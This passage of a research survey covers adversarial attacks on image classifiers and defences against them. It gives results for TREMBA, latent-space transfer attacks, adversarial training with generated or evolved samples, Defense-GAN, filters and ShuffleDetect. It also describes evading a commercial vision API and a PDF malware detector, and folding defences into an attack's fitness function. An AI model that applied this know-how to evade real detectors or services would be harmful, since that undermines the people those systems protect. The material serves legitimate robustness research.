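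The tanh function returns values between −1 and 1, so no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon$, whatever vector the search tries. The generator is not a GAN because it has no discriminator. The attacker trains it to fool source networks that the attacker owns, using a loss that also rewards fooling them by a safety margin, which helps the perturbations transfer to other networks.

The attack on a new network starts from the embedding $\mathcal{E}(x)$. If the first perturbation fails, NES uses the target network's scores to adjust the embedding. Nearly every point in the embedding space produces a pattern that can fool some network, so the search wastes few queries on harmless noise. When the chosen class was the tench, a freshwater fish, the perturbations contained patterns like fish scales.

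For the ImageNet tests, Huang and Zhang trained the generator on 49,000 photographs against four source networks and attacked another 1,000 photographs. Each pixel value could change by about 0.03, and each attack could use up to 50,000 queries to make the target network classify the photograph as "tench". They compared TREMBA with plain NES and with NES started from a perturbation produced by a gradient attack on the same four networks. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

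| Target | NES | NES, transferred start | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 94.9% (12,283) | 96.3% (6,854) | 98.5% (853) |
| ResNet34 | 93.9% (14,418) | 96.0% (8,737) | 96.4% (1,206) |
| DenseNet121 | 95.7% (12,538) | 96.6% (8,627) | 98.5% (1,124) |
| MobileNetV2 | 97.8% (10,276) | 98.0% (9,375) | 99.2% (1,210) |

TREMBA needed 88% to 93% fewer queries than plain NES. It needed 86% to 88% fewer than the attack in the middle column, which is the fairer comparison because that attack had the same source networks. If an attack failed more often than the most successful one, the averages count each extra failure as the full 50,000 queries.

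The savings evidently depend more on training the decoder on adversarial patterns than on reducing the number of dimensions to search. AutoZOOM can also search a small space, the embedding of an autoencoder, but that autoencoder has learned only to reproduce photographs. AutoZOOM succeeded in 26% to 32% of these attacks and used about 40,000 queries on average.

For untargeted attacks at the same limit, TREMBA averaged 61 to 183 queries, compared with 441 to 838 for NES with a transferred start. At a limit of 0.05, TREMBA needed 8 to 27. Square Attack needs only a few dozen on similar networks at that limit, without any source networks. A fairer comparison would be with Square Attack after trying transferred images first, which saved many queries in the tests by Suya and colleagues, but Huang and Zhang's comparison predates it.

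Defended networks resisted more. Huang and Zhang trained the generator against one adversarially trained network and attacked another, with any wrong class allowed:

| Defended target | NES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 32.2% (24,521) | 42.7% (2,528) |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt101 | 29.7% (26,526) | 49.6% (5,985) |

More than half of the attacks still failed, but the improvement over NES was large. Because the source network was robust too, the improvement also fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that robust networks respond to different levels of detail than ordinary ones do.

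In a test on Google's commercial image-recognition service, TREMBA succeeded on nine of ten photographs with an average of 8 queries, while plain NES succeeded on seven with an average of 245. Ten photographs are too few to estimate success rates precisely. An attack also counted as a success if it changed the top label, which is a weak requirement because the service can give one photograph several correct labels.

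The survey *Back in Black* (2021) describes TREMBA's mix of transfer and queries as unique among the attacks it covers. TREMBA appeals to attackers mainly because its training sends no queries to the target model. AdvGAN's dynamic distillation has to query each new target model during training, so it saves queries only over many images, whereas TREMBA can save them from the first image. The attacker still needs suitable photographs, source networks and computing time. A targeted attack also needs a separate generator for each target class, so covering ImageNet takes a thousand generators. Huang and Zhang suggest giving the generator the class as an input, as AI-GAN later did.

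### Latent search with gradients

An attacker who owns a network similar to the target can search the latent space with gradients instead of evolution. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) does this with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Without querying the target, the attack encodes a photograph, adjusts the latent code for 150 gradient steps to raise the loss of the attacker's network, and decodes the result. At each step it averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped versions, so that the change still works after other networks prepare the image as input.

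Using a ResNet-50, the attack fooled four transformers 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best of seven other transfer attacks. But on each of the four other convolutional networks, at least one of the other attacks did better. Shaar and colleagues attribute the good transfer to the decoder, which turns small changes in the code into broad, smooth changes in the picture instead of fine-grained ones.

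Unlike the evolutionary studies, this one includes a baseline that encodes and decodes the photographs without any attack. The baseline had a success rate of 10.2% and an FID of 34.6, compared with 89.9% and 96.9 for the full attack. Part of the loss of quality therefore comes from the autoencoder.

The changes are easy to see. Eight participants viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of the attacked ones. The figure for DiffAttack's images was 57.0%, although that attack was much weaker, with an average success rate of 51.1%.

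The stated limit of 16/255, or about 0.063, on the change to each pixel value is only a penalty in the loss, and the attack exceeds it. Shaar and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of average pixel error, of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.077 per value. An attack that stayed within the limit would score at least 24.05 decibels. Some of this attack's lead over rivals that kept to the limit may therefore come from larger changes.

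## Do evolved or GAN-made samples help to defend a classifier?

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

An attack approximates the inner maximum. For each batch of training images, it searches for perturbations that fool the current network, and the next training step adjusts $\theta$ so that the network labels the altered images correctly. Because the network changes with every step, the attack has to make new samples throughout training. If it misses a damaging perturbation, the network may never learn to resist it.

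### What the training samples cost

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through the data with ten steps of PGD per image takes 500,000 gradient computations. As a rough rule, each gradient takes as long as three ordinary classifications, which brings the total to the equivalent of 1.5 million classifications. At GenAttack's median of 804 queries per image, an evolutionary attack would need about 40 million, or 27 times as many. An untargeted search would need fewer queries, but it would have to continue past its first success to get near the worst perturbation.

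Defenders own the classifier and can compute its gradients, so they gain little from evolutionary search, which works without gradients. Evolutionary search is more useful for classifiers that have no gradients, such as random forests, and for data where a small step along the gradient doesn't produce a valid sample, such as computer files that must still work after the change.

A trained generator produces a perturbation in one pass, but it has to keep learning as the classifier changes, so how much time it saves depends on the attack it replaces. Liao (2023), in *Studies Advanced in Image Recognition based on Adversarial Learning*, considers GAN training more demanding than conventional adversarial training, while Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, argue that it saves time. Both can be right, because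 a generator can save little time over the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient per image, but could save more over PGD, which often needs ten or more.

### Training against a generator

Lee, Han and Lee (2017) introduced an early method of this kind in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*. Their generator receives the gradient of the classifier's loss for an image and returns a perturbation. The two networks are trained alternately, the generator to fool the classifier and the classifier to label both the original and the altered images correctly. *Generative Adversarial Trainer* also reports less overfitting than with other methods such as Dropout, which switches off random units during training. Less overfitting improves accuracy on ordinary images but is weak evidence of robustness.

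Besides saving computation, a generator may provide more varied samples. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) notes that multi-step gradient attacks tend to produce samples with little variety, and a generator might explore more of the permitted range.

Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud extended a similar scheme, in which the classifier $f$ takes the place of the GAN's discriminator:

$$\min_f \max_G \ \sum_i \Big[ \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \ell\big(f(x_i + \epsilon\, G(u_i)),\, y_i\big) \Big]$$

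The generator's input $u_i$ was the image alone, the image with random noise, the sign of the loss gradient, or the image with that sign. Two generators were trained at the same time to make the samples more varied. On CIFAR-10, the generators could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 during training, and the resulting classifier was about 45% accurate under attacks limited to 8/255.

All four versions were much more robust than the same network with ordinary training, but less accurate on unaltered images. Generators that received the gradient's sign produced the more robust classifiers, but this input requires an extra gradient for every image, which reduces the computation saved. The comparison used two attacks, FGSM and PGD with up to 100 steps. Neither attack supplied the training samples, so the gain extended beyond the generators' own perturbations, but both attacks rely on gradients.

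### Training on evolved samples

The clearest gain from evolved samples comes from malware detection. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) describes tests on SL2013, a classifier that detects malicious PDF files. EvadeML, an evolutionary attack, alters such files until the classifier accepts them. SL2013 initially withstood only 16% of the attacks. The researchers retrained it on the evolved files and attacked it again, repeating this until EvadeML could no longer find an evasive version of any of the 40 files used for retraining. After ten rounds, the classifier withstood 96% of the attacks.

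Retraining on altered lists of file features, instead of real altered files, raised the figure only to 62%. The evolved files evidently exposed weaknesses in the classifier that the altered lists did not. But the 96% measures resistance only to the attack that produced the training samples, so a different attack might succeed more often.

With images, evolution usually refines or selects samples made with gradients. Dong and colleagues describe several such methods in their survey. EMO-GAT evolves the mixture of adversarial samples in the training set to protect against more than one attack, and TRG-ASO evolves the settings of PGD during training. IGAff comes closer to training on evolved images, because its genetic algorithm searches for harmful combinations of changes such as rotation and scaling.

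Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, limit the computation the search needs. Their method, EvoUAD-AT, first makes an adversarial image with ten PGD steps. An evolution strategy then varies the image's features inside the network by shifting the mean and spread of each channel. It tries only eight candidates per image, runs each through only the last part of the network, and trains the network on the two that change its predictions most. It stores the search distribution for each image and continues from there when the image comes up again.

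The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. TRADES and MART are established forms of adversarial training. Of the nine methods compared with EvoUAD-AT, DHAT did best under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.80% | 51.40% | 50.17% | 47.68% |
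| TRADES | 82.45% | 52.21% | 50.29% | 48.88% |
| MART | 82.20% | 53.94% | 50.43% | 48.04% |
| DHAT | 85.59% | 54.46% | 52.08% | 50.34% |
| EvoUAD-AT | 86.83% | 55.78% | 53.35% | 52.02% |

EvoUAD-AT improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images, including under AutoAttack, which was not used in training. Under AutoAttack, it was more accurate than PGD training by 4.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Evolution accounts for only part of this gain, because EvoUAD-AT also changes the reference predictions and adds a term that matches gradients. The evolved samples are sets of internal features rather than images, and there may be no permitted image that produces them.

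### Cleaning images with a GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, left the classifier unchanged and used a GAN to clean its input. The GAN trains only on ordinary images. When an image $x$ arrives, the defence looks for the latent vector whose generated image is closest to it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. If the generator can draw a clean "seven" but not the attacker's noise, the noise disappears. The search follows gradients from several random starting vectors. With 10 starts and 200 steps each, for example, cleaning one image takes 2,000 passes through the generator.

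Liao lists these average accuracies, which match the results of the original MNIST tests. Average accuracy without an attack was 98.6%. RAND+FGSM adds a random step before FGSM, and MagNet is another method for cleaning images.

| Attack | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60.8% | 97.8% | 13.3% | 55.7% |
| RAND+FGSM | 8.7% | 97.4% | 13.2% | 58.9% |
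| Carlini and Wagner | 8.3% | 96.9% | 3.0% | 10.0% |

The 60.8% is probably a mistake. The original paper's accuracies for four networks add up to 0.608, so the average should be 15.2%. Liao also warns that Defense-GAN may adapt to particular attacks, but this is unlikely because its GAN never trains on adversarial samples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes a more serious limit: a poorly trained generator can greatly weaken the defence. If the generator cannot reproduce a clean photograph, the cleaning may cause errors.

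The tests in the table were also too easy. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* notes that they left the defence's strength against multi-step attacks unclear. An attacker can also take the cleaning into account. Defense-GAN removes only what its generator cannot produce. The latent search of Song and colleagues showed that a generator can produce images that a classifier gets wrong, and Defense-GAN should leave such images almost unchanged.

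Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this weakness in 2018 and succeeded in 45% of their attacks on Defense-GAN. An attack in a later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% by searching for pairs of latent vectors whose images are nearly identical but get different labels. According to the same paper, Carlini and Wagner had already defeated MagNet and APE-GAN, two cleaners that attackers can compute gradients through.

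Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of this defensive work. To clean an image, they add noise and then remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. This defence needs the same kind of adaptive testing as Defense-GAN. Diffusion models also supply ordinary images for adversarial training. For some of the tests of EvoUAD-AT, a diffusion model generated a million extra images, and each CIFAR-10 training batch contained seven generated images for every three real ones.

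Some defences also run an evolutionary algorithm on each input as it arrives. In their 2026 survey, Dong and colleagues describe RAILS, which evolves labelled examples around each input to help classify it, and a face-recognition system that evolves ways to remove the noise.

### Can a simple filter undo an evolved perturbation?

An ordinary image filter can also be used as a cleaner, instead of a neural network. Chitic, in *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, put such filters in front of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. The test used 90 evolved images, made from ten originals with nine target classes each. Before filtering, VGG16 gave each image a probability of at least 95% for its target class. The table shows how many still fooled it after filtering.

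| Filter | Still in the target class | Still in any wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 16 | 48 |
| Gaussian blur | 8 | 16 |
| Median filter | 3 | 12 |
| Unsharp mask | 86 | 86 |
| Unsharp mask, then median filter | 3 | 11 |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated changes. An unsharp mask, which strengthens contrast, left nearly all the attacks intact. Combining the two worked best because VGG16 also classified all ten filtered originals correctly, whereas blurring changed the label of four.

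Chitic then changed the attack's fitness function to include the target class's probability for the filtered copy of each candidate, so the new attack had to fool VGG16 both with and without the combined filter. It succeeded in 88% of 4,500 runs, compared with 98% for the original attack, and usually needed more generations. In a smaller test with ten originals, the success rate fell by less than one percentage point. The thesis's introduction says the change did not reduce the success rate, which is nearly true of the smaller test but not of the larger one.

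Most of the new images also survived the median filter and the unsharp mask when each was applied alone. Blurring still worked fairly well as a defense. Of 87 images, only 16 stayed in the target class and 23 in any wrong class. But an attacker could include blurring in the fitness too. If the filter is part of the system that the attacker queries, the attacker doesn't need to know about it, because every score reflects its effect.

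### Detecting evolved images by shuffling them

Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2023), in *ShuffleDetect*, try to recognise adversarial images instead of repairing them. Their detector works as follows:

1. It records the classifier's label for the image.
2. It cuts the image, which measures 224 by 224 pixels, into 16 square patches and rearranges them at random.
3. It classifies the rearranged image and checks whether the label has changed.
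4. It repeats this for 100 arrangements and raises an alarm if the share of changed labels reaches a threshold.

Shuffling an image's patches can reveal an attack because a clean photograph often keeps its label, while an adversarial perturbation usually stops working. Chitic and colleagues tested this method on ten ImageNet networks with 100 photographs. On average, 34.7% of the arrangements changed the label of a clean photograph, compared with 99.9% for targeted evolved images and 91.2% for untargeted ones. The untargeted images may be harder to detect because their wrong label is often similar to the right one, so the classifier can still choose that wrong label after the patches are shuffled.

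At a threshold of 91%, the detector caught all the targeted evolved images and 79% of the untargeted ones. It caught only 51% to 70% of the images from most untargeted gradient attacks. Evolved images are therefore relatively easy to detect, perhaps because the search stopped as soon as the label changed and left them close to the decision boundary.

False alarms are a larger problem. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 15% of clean photographs on average, and between 8% and 23% depending on the network. If 10 of 10,000 submitted images were adversarial, the detector would flag about 1,500 clean images even if it caught all ten adversarial ones. Lowering the threshold to 51% would raise the false alarm rate to 32.7%. Checking one image took about eight seconds, although the classifications can run in parallel.

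An attacker could also add rearranged copies to the fitness function, as Chitic did with filtered copies. This would take more queries, but the attacker could use a few arrangements at a time. Chitic and colleagues warn that a detector that always uses the same arrangements is easier to evade, because an attacker may work out what they are.

### Using gradient-free search to test a defence

A defence can make gradient attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. Reducing the bit depth of images, for example, hides the gradients but stopped few of GenAttack's attempts.

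AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, tests for hidden gradients by combining three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. If Square Attack often succeeds where the gradient attacks fail, the defence is probably hiding its gradients.

Testing with PGD alone can change which defence looks better. In the CIFAR-10 table above, MART is 1.7 percentage points more accurate than TRADES under PGD but 0.8 points less accurate under AutoAttack. On SVHN, MART's accuracy falls from 58.48% under PGD to 48.44% under AutoAttack, while TRADES's falls from 58.10% to 52.62%. These drops do not prove that MART hides gradients, because AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks are also stronger than 20 steps of PGD.

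Like GenAttack, Square Attack has trouble with defences that behave randomly, because chance can then decide whether the attack keeps a square. Defense-GAN's random starting vectors can cause this problem. Researchers who test such a defence need to average over its randomness or design an attack specifically for it.
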